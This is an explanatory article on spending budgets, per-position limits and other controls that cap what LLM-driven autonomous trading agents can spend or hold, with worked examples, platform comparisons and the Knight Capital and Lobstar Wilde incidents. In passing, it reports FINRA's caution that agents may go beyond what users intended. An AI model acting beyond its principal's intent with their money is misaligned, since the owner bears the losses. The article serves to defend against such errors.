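# Cumulative spending budgets and per-position limits as risk controls for autonomous trading agents

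## How an autonomous trading agent turns decisions into exposure

An autonomous trading agent is software that chooses and places orders in a financial market without a person approving each one. Trading firms have run automated strategies for decades, using rules that programmers fixed in advance. Many newer agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, so a customer can state an aim in plain English and let the software decide which stock to trade, when, and how much. Two limits can contain what such an agent does with the money. A cumulative spending budget caps its total spending across all assets over a stated period. A per-position limit caps how much it may hold in any one asset, however many orders it took to build the holding.

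Both limits are meant to control exposure, the amount of money whose value depends on the price of an asset or group of assets. A person with $10,000 in cash has no exposure to the stock market. If they buy $2,000 of shares, their exposure is $2,000, and a 10% fall in the price of those shares costs them $200.

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies of language-model trading and related work, and describes the agent's operation as a loop. The software takes in prices and news, retrieves a record of earlier decisions, reasons its way to a candidate action and turns that action into an order. The market's response then becomes input for the next round. Conventional quantitative models typically stop at a prediction, which a person or another program has to act on. The survey's core group of 80 studies includes only systems that produce something tradable, such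 as an order or a change of position, and whose actions researchers had evaluated in a backtest (a replay of past prices), a simulation or a live market. This criterion marks the point at which money comes in, because a wrong forecast costs nothing until a person or program trades on it.

### One trade, from decision to gain or loss

The example from here on is a $10,000 cash account in which an agent buys shares without borrowing. Suppose the owner tells the agent to buy $250 of a certain stock whenever its price falls by 2% or more in a day. Robinhood, a US retail broker, gives customers a sample instruction of this kind on its help page *Agentic Trading overview*. The list of agent tools in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* shows the steps between that instruction and owning the shares.

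The agent requests a quote, which returns the current price and the previous day's close. The stock closed at $52 and now trades at $50, so the condition holds. A second request returns the account's buying power, the money available for purchases, which is the full $10,000. A third confirms that the stock is open for trading and shows whether the agent can buy fractions of a share. The agent can then simulate the order to check for warnings before placing it. Robinhood lists the simulation and the order as separate tools. Unlike a hard limit, a warning doesn't stop the agent from placing the order.

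Placing the order does not yet create exposure. An order is a request to trade. A market order accepts the best price available, while a limit order sets the worst price the buyer will take. Until a seller takes the other side, the account still holds only cash and the agent can cancel. The completed trade is called the fill, and it may happen in pieces and at a price somewhat different from the quote. If the whole order fills at $50, the account holds five shares worth $250 and $9,750 in cash. Fees aside, the total is still $10,000, but $250 of it is now in shares whose value changes by the minute.

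The five shares are now an open position with a cost basis of $250, the amount the agent paid. The cost basis stays fixed, while the market value, which is what the shares would sell for now, changes with the price. If the price rises to $60, the market value is $300 and the unrealized gain is $50. If it falls to $40, the market value is $200 and the unrealized loss is $50. Exposure is measured by market value, so at $60 the account has $300 at risk in this stock even though the agent has bought no more shares. Selling the shares ends the exposure. If the agent sells all five at $40, it receives $200, the cash balance rises to $9,950, and the $50 loss is final. Robinhood's tool for viewing stock positions returns quantity and cost basis, so an agent relying on it needs a fresh quote to calculate what a holding is worth.

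Notional value is the full value of the asset that a trade controls. For shares bought outright, it equals the price paid, but for other instruments it can be far larger. For example, an option bought for $200 may control $5,000 of shares.

Published research does not always describe what happens between order and fill. Of the 80 systems in Xia and colleagues' core group, 47 had a description of how orders execute, and 47 had explicit transaction costs. A backtest that fills every order instantly at the quoted price treats a decision and the resulting exposure as the same thing. In a live account, they can differ in size and timing, and a limit has to account for the difference.

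It also makes sense to apply limits to orders, because the reasoning that precedes them is hard to control. Robinhood warns customers that agents can misinterpret instructions and act on outdated information. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, cautioned in its 2026 report that agents may go beyond what a user intended and make decisions that are difficult to follow. A rule that refuses any order above $250 can be enforced without knowing why the agent placed the order. But it does not limit exposure that grows without an order, as it did when the price rose from $50 to $60.

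### Who lets agents trade, and who bears the losses

Retail brokers opened their platforms to such agents in 2026. Robinhood (2026) launched its service on May 27. Customers deposit money in a dedicated account and connect an outside agent to trade from it. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use external services. The agent can read the customer's other Robinhood accounts, including balances, positions and order history, but can trade only in the dedicated one. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. At launch the agent could buy only stocks. Finder, a financial comparison site, reports in its guide to the product that Robinhood has since added options and crypto.

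On September 29 Robinhood (2026) announced a second version, Robinhood Agents, which runs inside the broker's own app and needs no outside software. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but the company's announcement said only that the feature would reach eligible US customers "soon". Roberts also reports that users can limit how much the agent trades at a time. In the app version, customers approve each trade unless they switch that setting off, and Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* presents these approvals as one of the product's main controls. The software counts as an autonomous trading agent in the sense used here only when approvals are off, because otherwise it only proposes trades. Finder notes that approvals for outside agents are still rolling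 out and that some customers do not have them.

The published usage figures do not show how much money agents have at risk. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts in early July, Robinhood reported over 150,000 in late September, and Finder's guide gives about 200,000. Robinhood says agents *use its tools* almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes this as "transacting", but tool use includes fetching price quotes. Across 150,000 accounts, that is about 200 requests per account per day, most of which may not be orders. A Robinhood vice president told The Information that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research. Finder also cites more than $1.6 billion of notional trading volume, or about $8,000 per account, but volume adds up trades over time and does not measure how much money was at risk on any given day. An agent that buys and resells the same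 $250 of shares every day adds to the volume each time and may hold nothing overnight.

Other firms made different choices about which funds an agent can use. Coinbase for Agents, which the crypto exchange launched in June 2026, lets an agent trade crypto and derivatives from either an isolated portfolio or the customer's main Coinbase account. Coinbase plans to add customer-set limits on spending and trade size later. Webull connects outside agents to the customer's primary brokerage account. Public and SoFi keep the AI inside their own apps, while eToro, like Coinbase, accepts outside agents through MCP.

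If an agent trades from a separately funded account and can only buy shares outright, the owner cannot lose more than the deposit. But the deposit doesn't limit how the agent trades within the account. The agent could put all $10,000 into one company on the first morning. It could also buy and sell $10,000 of shares many times over, paying trading costs on each round. Robinhood did offer a spending limit and optional monthly limits on the agentic credit card it launched the same day in May.

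The customer bears the agent's losses. Robinhood's terms state that "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent" and that the company does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the outside agents that customers connect. Finder compared the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Public makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether a strategy is suitable. Webull accepts no liability for losses from automated or AI-directed decisions. Robinhood's support staff can help settle a dispute by comparing what the customer asked for with what the agent did, but the company's terms disclaim responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions.

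The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer when a broker fails and assets go missing. It does not cover a fall in the value of an investment, so it does not protect a customer whose agent makes an unwanted purchase through a solvent broker.

LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, points out that a contract between broker and customer does not settle the regulatory questions. One of these is whether a system that makes trades for a retail customer is giving investment advice under US law. If it is, regulators would have to decide whether the adviser is the developer of the agent, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to users. Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting an agent to be advice, and sees a customer who follows one as being in much the same situation as someone who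 asked a friend. House Democrats pressed the Securities and Exchange Commission in June on how it oversees agentic trading, and Finder found no public reply. A regulator or court may one day make the firms bear some of the losses from agents' trades, but an owner who sets up an agent now should assume that nobody will refund a bad trade.

### Four limits, and what each one measures

That makes it worth deciding beforehand how large a mistake can get. Four kinds of limit are common, and they measure different things, though product descriptions often group them under words like "controls" or "guardrails". The owner of the example account has set three of them.

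| Limit | What it measures | Time frame | Example account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order cap | Value of a single order | When the agent sends it | $250 |
| Per-position limit | Amount held in one asset | Any given moment | $1,000 |
| Cumulative spending budget | Total purchases across all assets | A stated period | $3,000 in any rolling 30 days |
| Loss halt | Losses so far | Since a reference point, such as the account's highest value | None set |

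The order cap stops a single oversized instruction. Finder reports that in February 2026 an AI bot called Lobstar Wilde meant to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent its entire holdings, worth about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account. This was a transfer, not a trade, and the bot was not a customer of any of the five platforms, but a cap on single transactions can stop this kind of error if the bot cannot override it. The cap does not limit repeated orders. Four orders of $250 in the same stock all pass it, and together they take the holding to the per-position limit of $1,000. Twelve such orders, in any mix of stocks, use up the 30-day budget.

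A loss halt differs from the other three because it responds to results. It stops new trading once losses pass a threshold, often based on drawdown, which is the fall in the account's value from its highest point so far. The halt can't prevent the losses that trigger it, and it leaves existing holdings in place, which can keep losing value.

The budget and the per-position limit are both dollar figures that can block a purchase, but they limit different kinds of quantity. The budget limits a flow, which is the amount the agent spends over a period of time. The per-position limit applies to what economists call a stock (unrelated to company shares), which here is the amount the agent holds in one position at a given moment.

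In the example account, cumulative spending and current exposure can differ widely. Suppose the agent buys $250 of one company's shares each morning and sells them each afternoon. After twelve trading days it has made $3,000 of purchases, and the budget blocks the thirteenth. The per-position limit never blocks a purchase, because the agent never holds more than about $250 of any company's shares. Now suppose the agent bought $1,000 of one company's shares in the spring and has not traded since. None of that spending falls within the last 30 days, so the whole $3,000 budget is available again. The $1,000 is still exposed, however, and if the share price has not changed, the per-position limit blocks any further purchase of that company's shares even though the budget would allow it.

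An agent's 30-day spending total and its exposure can diverge as time passes, even if it makes no trades. The total counts only the most recent 30 days, so a $250 purchase made on day 1 drops out on day 31 and frees $250 for new spending, though the shares may still be in the account.

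## Cumulative spending budgets: what is counted, and over what period

The owner of the example account allows $3,000 of purchases in any rolling 30 days. This rule doesn't specify when to count an order that may take hours to fill, whether cash from sales restores the budget, or whether fees count toward it. Depending on how the software handles these, the limit can stop an agent after six round trips or let it trade until the account is almost empty.

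### Checking one order against the budget

When the agent proposes a purchase, the software that enforces the budget accepts it only if

P + R + q ≤ B

B is the budget, P is the total of purchases filled within the window, and q is the value of the proposed order. R is the total of reservations, the budget set aside for orders still waiting to fill.

Suppose the agent has bought $2,500 of shares in the last 30 days and has one $250 limit order waiting for a seller. Another $250 order brings the sum to exactly $3,000, and the software accepts it. The software refuses the next one, even though only $2,500 has left the account. When a waiting order fills, its $250 moves from R to P and the sum stays the same. If the agent cancels the order instead, the $250 becomes available again.

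Without R, an agent that had bought nothing yet could send forty $250 limit orders in a minute. Each would pass because P would still be zero, and a dip in prices could then fill them all, spending $10,000. Coinbase's *Trading Rules* avoid a similar problem with account balances by putting a hold on the funds each order needs. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) offers brokers a daily limit that counts waiting and completed orders together. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2024) records that NYSE added two variants at the request of market participants, one for completed orders only and one for waiting orders only. The completed-only version has the same gap as a budget without R, and the waiting-only version is not a cumulative budget, since an order stops counting as soon as it fills.

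The value of q is sometimes an estimate, because a market order has no fixed price when the agent sends it. For that reason, Cboe's *Risk Limit Types*, a specification from another US exchange operator, leaves unfilled market orders out of the total, so a burst of them adds nothing until the trades happen. Coinbase estimates the value at submission, without fees, and warns that a market order can fill for more. If an agent orders five shares at a quoted $50 and the order fills at $51, the purchase costs $255. Twelve such orders are counted as $3,000, which fits a $3,000 budget, but they cost $3,060. The agent can avoid the overrun by stating the dollar amount to spend instead of the number of shares. If a limit applies and Coinbase cannot value an order, it refuses the order.

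### Purchases, net outlay or turnover

Once the agent starts selling, the software can calculate the total in three ways. Gross purchases are everything the agent buys, regardless of sales. Net outlay is purchases minus the proceeds of sales, so selling refills the budget. Gross turnover is purchases plus sales. Cboe offers brokers both gross and net limits. The gross limit applies to buys plus sells, and the net limit applies to the absolute difference between them, so heavy selling can also breach it.

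The choice matters most for an agent that buys and sells the same thing repeatedly. Suppose the agent spends $250 on shares in each round trip and loses 0.5%, or $1.25, to fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. If the share price doesn't change, the agent gets $248.75 back each time.

| Counting rule | Added by each round trip | Round trips before the $3,000 budget blocks a purchase | Trading costs by then |
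|---|---|---|---|
| Gross turnover | $498.75 | 6 | $7.50 |
| Gross purchases | $250 | 12 | $15 |
| Net outlay | $1.25 | 2,201, if all fall within 30 days | $2,751.25 |

A budget that counts net outlay over a rolling window may never block an order, even as losses drain the account. An agent that makes 73 evenly spaced round trips a day has a net outlay of at most $2,737.50 in any 30-day window, which leaves just enough of the budget for the next $250 purchase. It loses about $91 a day, so after 107 days the $10,000 account cannot fund another $250 order.

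Net outlay tracks how much cash has gone into the market and not come back, which is closer to what many owners care about. If the agent sells $1,000 of one stock to buy $1,000 of another, the owner has no more money at risk than before, yet a gross purchases budget counts $1,000 and a turnover budget counts $2,000. But net outlay also lets the agent enlarge its budget by selling old holdings. After selling $1,000 of shares bought last spring, it could make $4,000 of purchases in 30 days. A floor at zero lets sales cancel recent purchases without pushing the total below zero. This fixes the problem only when the sale comes before the purchases, and it does not limit round trips.

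Gross turnover is the strictest rule, and it can be too strict. When the budget runs out, the software refuses sales too, which could leave the agent unable to get out of a falling stock. For an account that only buys shares outright, gross purchases is the better default because it stops churn and never blocks a sale. The example account uses it from here on.

### What four products count

Coinbase was still planning customer-set limits when it launched its agent service in June, and has since released them. The payments news site The Paypers reports that they run on Coinbase's servers, where the agent cannot change them. The customer can set a maximum for each order and a maximum for all orders over a rolling 24 hours. Coinbase checks every new or edited order against both, refuses any that would exceed either, and returns an error showing how much of the limit remains. The limits never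 block cancellations.

The limits do not apply to closing a position, which protects the agent's ability to exit. Coinbase does not specify in its rules whether selling crypto or shares bought outright counts as closing. If it does, the 24-hour limit works like a gross purchases budget, and an agent with a $3,000 limit could make twelve of the $250 round trips in a day. If it does not, the limit works like a gross turnover budget, and the agent could make six. A customer can find out with a small test trade, since the agent can look up its current limits.

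In crypto, buying and selling are often both swaps of one token for another, so a spending budget needs a rule for which swaps count as spending. The crypto wallet company MetaMask limits the total value that can leave an agent's wallet over a rolling 24 hours. In the example in MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, an agent swaps 10 USDC, a token designed to be worth one dollar, for the cryptocurrency ETH, then swaps the ETH for DAI, another dollar token. MetaMask counts $10 for each swap, or $20 of gross turnover, although the agent ends up back in dollar tokens. If an agent goes over the limit, the owner receives a two-factor authentication request and can still approve the transaction. The count omits some signed permissions that can let another program move tokens later.

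Circle, the company behind USDC, would count the same route as $10. Its caps cover only USDC and its euro counterpart EURC, so the swap from ETH to DAI falls outside them. Circle also counts spending earlier, at the token approval that many swaps require. This approval allows a program on the blockchain to withdraw up to a stated amount from the wallet. Circle counts the whole approval when the agent submits it and does not count the swap again, so an agent that approves $1,000 in order to swap $250 has used $1,000 of its budget. Counting the full amount is reasonable because the program can still withdraw the remaining $750 outside Circle's systems, where Circle's checks do not apply.

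Base, a blockchain network developed by Coinbase, lets an account owner grant a "spend permission". Base's *Use Spend Permissions* lists algorithmic trading among the uses. According to Base's *Spend Permissions*, each permission specifies a spender, a single token, and the amount the spender may take in each period. Tokens count toward that amount when they move from the owner's account to the spender. If the spender is a trading agent's own wallet, the permission limits how much money the agent receives, but not how often it trades that money afterwards. An owner who grants permissions for USDC and for ETH sets two separate allowances, with no combined dollar total.

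Services also differ in their default limits and in how they treat a limit of zero. A Coinbase customer who sets no limit has none, while a Circle wallet without custom limits has a cap of 100 USDC a month. Setting a Coinbase limit to zero pauses all agent orders, but according to FluxaPay's *Spend Limit (per agent)*, setting its monthly cap on payments by AI agents to zero switches the cap off.

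### Fixed and rolling windows

Base uses fixed windows, counted from a start time written into the permission, and resets the used allowance to zero at the end of each one. FluxaPay resets its monthly count on the first day of each calendar month. MetaMask's agent wallet uses a rolling 24-hour window, but its separate toolkit for developers offers allowances that reset at the start of each period.

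With a fixed monthly budget of $3,000, an agent can buy $3,000 of shares on January 31 and another $3,000 on February 1, spending $6,000 in two days without exceeding either month's budget. A fixed budget of B per period permits up to 2B of spending in a stretch as long as one period, because that stretch can overlap two periods. Under a rolling 30-day window with the same limit, the January 31 purchases count until March 2 in a non-leap year, and the agent can buy no more than $3,000 of shares in any 30-day stretch.

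The difference matters even if the agent never tries to exploit the reset. If an agent stuck in a loop uses up its monthly budget on the evening of January 31, a fixed budget lets it start spending again at midnight, while a rolling budget gives the owner 30 days to notice the problem.

Rolling windows require more record-keeping because the software has to store the time and value of each purchase instead of one running total. Also, if the agent spends a large amount at once, the same amount becomes available again at once, unless the owner paces its release. For example, an agent with a 30-day limit of $3,000 that spends it all on the morning of March 1 can spend nothing more until March 31, when the full $3,000 becomes available again.

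The length of the window matters as much as its type. Coinbase's 24-hour limit cannot reproduce the example budget. A $250 limit would allow one full-sized order a day, or $7,500 over 30 days, while a $100 limit would keep the 30-day total at $3,000 but block every $250 order. Circle handles this by requiring anyone who sets a custom limit to set four caps, per transaction, day, week and month, with none larger than the next. Circle's guide doesn't specify whether these windows roll or reset, but the shorter caps help either way. If every cap reset at the same midnight, a $250 daily cap would still limit spending over the days on either side to $500, whereas the $3,000 monthly cap alone would allow $6,000.

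### Errors that add up

A budget is most useful when each order looks reasonable on its own. An owner might tell an agent to buy $250 of a stock that has fallen 2% in a day. That condition can hold all afternoon, so an agent that checks every minute and treats each check as a new reason to buy will send a $250 order every minute. A per-position limit would soon stop this in a single stock, but if the instruction covers any stock in an index and the market is falling, the agent can keep finding new ones to buy. A $3,000 budget would stop it after twelve orders.

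Duplicate orders can occur when the connection drops before confirmation arrives and the agent sends the order again. Coinbase warns of a similar problem with the small payments its agents can make for market data. If a payment request times out, the agent should reuse the original identifier, because a new one can create another hold on the money. A cumulative budget cannot recognize duplicates, but it limits the number of copies because each one uses up some of the budget. Preventing duplicates takes a separate check. NYSE lists controls for duplicate orders and for the rate of orders alongside its cumulative limits.

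Some mistakes are too small for any single check to catch. When Coinbase tested order creation with various Claude and ChatGPT models, it found that the cheaper ones might order the wrong product, such as ETH priced in dollars instead of ETH priced in USDC. One such error costs little, but a hundred, each with a different cause, could be expensive, and nobody can write a rule for each in advance. As long as the agent buys shares outright, the budget limits the loss on its purchases in any 30 days to $3,000 plus trading costs, whatever the cause.

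### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when a program with no working cumulative limit ran for 45 minutes. Knight was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its software was a conventional order router with no language model, but it sent orders without a person approving each one. This account follows the SEC's findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which the firm neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

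The router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, kept a cumulative count of the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting step earlier in the code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, the function would keep sending child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

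In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for an NYSE program for retail orders, which was due to start on August 1. The new code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but 212 parent orders triggered Power Peg on the eighth server. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but SMARS never received that information. In about 45 minutes, SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and a short position of about $3.15 billion in another 74, where it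 had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them before the 9:30 opening. Once trading went wrong, the technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. According to the SEC, one attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

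Knight had set a $2 million position limit on its 33 Account, which held trades that its systems could not match to a parent order, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. Knight also had no firm-wide capital threshold that would automatically block orders. Its main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it lagged when trading was heavy. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the people monitoring it had to remember them. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account at the opening, but the router kept sending orders.

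The SEC found that Knight was slow to understand and fix the problem partly because it had not linked these thresholds to order entry. How much a working limit would have saved depends on where the firm had set it. As a rough estimate, if the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second.

A cap on order size would have done little, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. The counting rule would have mattered a great deal. The long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion but netted to only about $350 million, so a firm-wide limit on net outlay would have counted about a twentieth of the total. A limit on purchases alone would have missed the short sales. For an agent that can sell short, gross turnover is the safer count, provided that the rules exempt trades that close a position.

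Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly generated quotes from test data. It fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from any source. A firm-wide cumulative limit would have applied to both errors, even if no one had predicted them. The limit would have had to run outside the router, because Power Peg's own cumulative count had failed along with the rest of the function. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

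### All of it in one stock

The budget counts total purchases, regardless of how they are spread across assets. If the agent makes twelve $250 purchases of one company's shares and the price then falls by 40%, it loses $1,200. If it instead spends $250 on shares in each of twelve companies and one of them falls by 40%, it loses $100. Both cases use $3,000 of the budget. The spending caps at Coinbase, MetaMask and Circle work the same way. Circle also lets owners restrict which programs and addresses an agent can deal with, but that does not limit how much the agent puts into any one asset.

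A smaller budget would reduce the largest possible holding, but it would also restrict purchases that don't create a large holding. To keep a single stock to $1,000 through the budget alone, the owner would have to limit the agent's total purchases across all stocks to $1,000. Even then, the agent could buy another $1,000 of the same shares after 30 days.

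## Per-position limits: what counts as one position, and how its size is measured

A per-position limit can prevent a large holding in one asset without restricting purchases of other assets. In the example account, the limit is $1,000, or 10% of the $10,000 the owner deposited. How much the agent can hold under this limit depends on which holdings count as one asset and how the software values them.

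### Checking an order against the limit

When the agent proposes a purchase, the software that enforces the limit accepts it only if

H + O + q ≤ L

L is the limit, H is the amount the agent already holds in that asset, O is the total of its open buy orders for the same asset, and q is the value of the proposed order.

As with the budget, orders still waiting to fill count toward the total. An agent that holds $500 of a company's shares and has a $250 order waiting can place only one more $250 order. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from a futures industry association, recommends counting open orders this way and repeating the check whenever the agent changes an order. Otherwise the agent could place a $50 order and then edit it to $5,000.

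Open sell orders should not reduce the sum, since they may never fill. If they reduced it, an agent with $1,000 of shares could offer them at a price nobody will pay and buy another $1,000. A completed sale does reduce H, so an agent that sells $250 of shares can buy them back a minute later.

An order cap is separate from a position limit. FIA describes the order cap as a protection against "fat-finger" errors, where someone enters too large a quantity, and the position limit as a protection against accidental overtrading. Without a position limit, the agent in the example account could put 30% of the account into one company in twelve orders and stay within its order cap and budget. The position limit would still let the agent spend the whole $1,000 in one order if there were no order cap, at whatever price was available for a thinly traded stock.

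Position limits may not be available to retail customers. Finder's comparison of five platforms lists trade-size caps and restrictions on which assets the agent can trade at Coinbase, but no cap on the size of a single holding at any of the five.

### Measuring the size of a position

The owner can set the limit in dollars or as a percentage of the account. If losses shrink the account to $7,000, a fixed limit of $1,000 lets the agent put 14% of it in one company, while a limit of 10% of current value drops to $700. If the account grows to $15,000, the percentage limit rises to $1,500. A limit of 10% of the *starting* value stays at $1,000 in both cases, so it is a fixed limit.

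The next choice is whether to measure the holding by cost basis or market value. Suppose the agent paid $500 for ten shares and the limit is $1,000.

| Share price now | Market value of holding | Room to buy more, measured at cost | Room to buy more, measured at market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| $150 | $1,500 | $500 | None |
| $25 | $250 | $500 | $750 |

Neither measure limits both the market value of a holding and the total spent on it. At a share price of $150, a limit measured at cost lets the agent add to a holding already worth $1,500. At $25, a limit measured at market value lets the agent raise its total outlay on the company to $1,250, and any further fall in the price would let it spend more.

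A safer rule is to use whichever measure is larger. It would block any further purchase at a share price of $150 and allow another $500 at $25. But even this limit resets after a sale. If the agent sells the ten shares at $25, it loses $250, but its holding is now zero by either measure, so it can put a full $1,000 into the same company.

None of these rules stops a rise in price from taking a holding past the limit, as it does at $150. To bring the holding back to $1,000, the owner would need another rule that automatically sells the excess. That would mean selling part of a successful investment, and it might create a tax bill. Many owners may prefer a limit that only blocks purchases, so that they can decide about sales themselves.

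A dollar limit also permits very different risks in different assets. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, examined 6,400 closed positions from a fleet of language-model agents trading crypto derivatives, mostly with simulated money at live prices. They sorted the positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had fluctuated over the previous 24 hours. Prices in the most volatile group fluctuated nearly six times as much as in the calmest, yet the median notional value of a position was $5,000 in the most volatile group and $3,500 in the calmest. The median position lost about 0.1% in the calmest group and about 1% in the most volatile.

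An owner can allow for this by dividing the most they are willing to lose on a position by a plausible percentage fall in its price. If that loss is $200, a stock that might fall 20% gets a limit of $1,000, while a token that might fall 80% gets $250. The limit is only as good as the guess about how far the price could fall, but it is better than treating a large company's stock and a week-old token as equally risky.

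### What counts as one position

The simplest rule treats each ticker symbol as a separate position, but it fails when two symbols represent the same business. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has two classes of listed shares that differ in voting rights. A $1,000 limit on each security would let the agent hold $2,000 of Alphabet shares, and bad news about the company would hurt both classes. A $1,000 limit on each issuer would apply to the two holdings combined.

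Funds are more difficult because they contain the company's shares indirectly. If the agent holds $1,000 of a company directly and $2,000 of a fund that has 7% of its assets in that company, its exposure to the company is

$1,000 + (7% × $2,000) = $1,140

Strictly, this breaches the limit. But counting exposure through funds requires up-to-date holdings for every fund the agent can buy, and for a broad index fund the correction is usually small. It is larger for a narrow fund. If the company makes up 25% of the fund, the same $2,000 adds $500 of exposure. A reasonable compromise is to include a fund's holdings only when one company makes up more than, say, 10% of it. The owner may also want a higher limit for broad funds, since $1,000 in a fund of 500 companies is much less concentrated than $1,000 in one of them.

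Prediction markets offer many contracts that depend on the same event. A contract pays $1 if a stated outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Suppose an agent spends $1,000 on a contract that a certain candidate will win a presidential election and another $1,000 on a contract that her party will win it. If her opponent wins, both contracts are worthless. A $1,000 limit on each contract would permit this $2,000 loss, even though the agent has made essentially one bet.

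Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, built a prediction-market agent, Raven-Agent, with a cap on the capital committed to correlated contracts on one event. Software outside the language model enforces this cap, along with limits on the size of each trade and the total of all open positions. If the event cap were $1,000, the agent could split that amount between the two election contracts but could not spend $1,000 on each.

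Adding up the cost of every contract can overstate the risk when the contracts offset each other. Suppose an election has only two candidates, and the agent buys 1,000 contracts on one at 60 cents and 1,000 on the other at 40 cents. It has spent $1,000 and will receive $1,000 whoever wins, so it can lose only the fees. A more precise rule would calculate the profit or loss under each outcome and limit the largest possible loss, which here is zero before fees. But the software would need the exact settlement terms of each contract. If it wrongly treats two contracts as offsetting, it will permit too much risk, so adding up the costs is the safer default.

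The owner also has to decide which accounts to include. If someone holds $5,000 of a company's shares in their main brokerage account and gives an agent a separate account with a $1,000 limit, their combined holding could reach $6,000. Professional firms have a similar problem. FIA notes that firms trading through several systems find it hard to get an accurate picture of their positions quickly, and says position limits should work as a "speed bump" alongside post-trade checks. In earlier guidance, FIA (2020) said firms might set limits at several levels of aggregation. An owner could do the same, with one limit for each security, another for each issuer and a third for a group such as all bank shares.

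### Mistakes that a position limit contains

One possible error is misreading a quantity. Suppose the owner asks for $250 of a $20 stock and the agent tries to buy 250 shares, worth $5,000. The order cap blocks a single order of that size. But if the agent or a program it uses splits the purchase into twenty $250 orders, each one passes. The position limit stops the purchases at $1,000, whereas the budget alone would let them reach $3,000.

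A position limit also prevents the agent from betting everything on a view it holds with unjustified confidence. Wang and colleagues replayed 58 trades from an archive of the agent's forecasts and compared two ways of dividing the same $580 among them. Staking $10 on each trade lost $62. Staking more where the forecast differed most from the market price lost $322, because some of the largest stakes went to forecasts that were confidently wrong. A spending budget would not have distinguished between the two methods, since both staked the same total. The sample is small, and Wang and colleagues did not test a position limit on its own, but the extra $260 of losses came entirely from position sizing.

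The last case is buying prompted by a single false report. Suppose a fake news story claims that a company is about to be taken over, and the agent buys another $250 of the company's shares each time it rereads the story. If the share price falls 25% when the company denies the report, an agent that has reached the $1,000 limit loses $250, while one that has spent its whole $3,000 budget on the shares loses $750.

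Some evidence suggests that a single input can influence agents' purchases this much. The agents in Barton and colleagues' fleet saw a list of the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three most traded assets. These nine assets accounted for 46.5% of new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected if agents had picked at random. The third-ranked gainer, the last gainer on the list, attracted about 1.75 times as many new positions as the fourth, although market conditions for the two were statistically indistinguishable. In an earlier trial with real money, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. The list was accurate, and Barton and colleagues do not trace the burst of buying to a false report, but a false list could probably steer purchases strongly too.

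### Lobstar Wilde, February 2026

A position limit could not have prevented the bot Lobstar Wilde from mistakenly giving away its entire holding of a token. The fullest account is SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave the bot a wallet with $50,000 of the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to turn it into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the bot and assigned 5% of the supply to its wallet. The bot began regularly buying small amounts of this token and sending them to people who asked for help online.

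On February 22 a user asked for 4 SOL, supposedly to treat his uncle's tetanus. According to Pash, an earlier session had crashed before the software saved its working memory, and the new session had no record of the tokens that strangers had given the bot. The bot bought a small amount to send, then checked its balance and found about 52 million tokens. It treated them all as the new purchase and sent the whole balance.

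*AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) describes a different error, in which the bot sent 1,000 times the intended 52,439 tokens. Pash's account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and Pash built the software.

Reports also disagree about the tokens' value. The bot's own message, which ForkLog reproduces, put it at a quarter of a million dollars, and Sikder gives a similar figure. SolanaFloor says $441,000 at the time of the transfer. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* (Oramas, 2026) reports that the tokens were worth $250,000 at the time and more than $420,000 later, which may explain the difference. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for only about $40,000 because there were too few buyers. That is the best available estimate of what Lobstar Wilde could have raised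 by selling them quickly. The bot's cost basis was close to zero, since strangers had given it the tokens.

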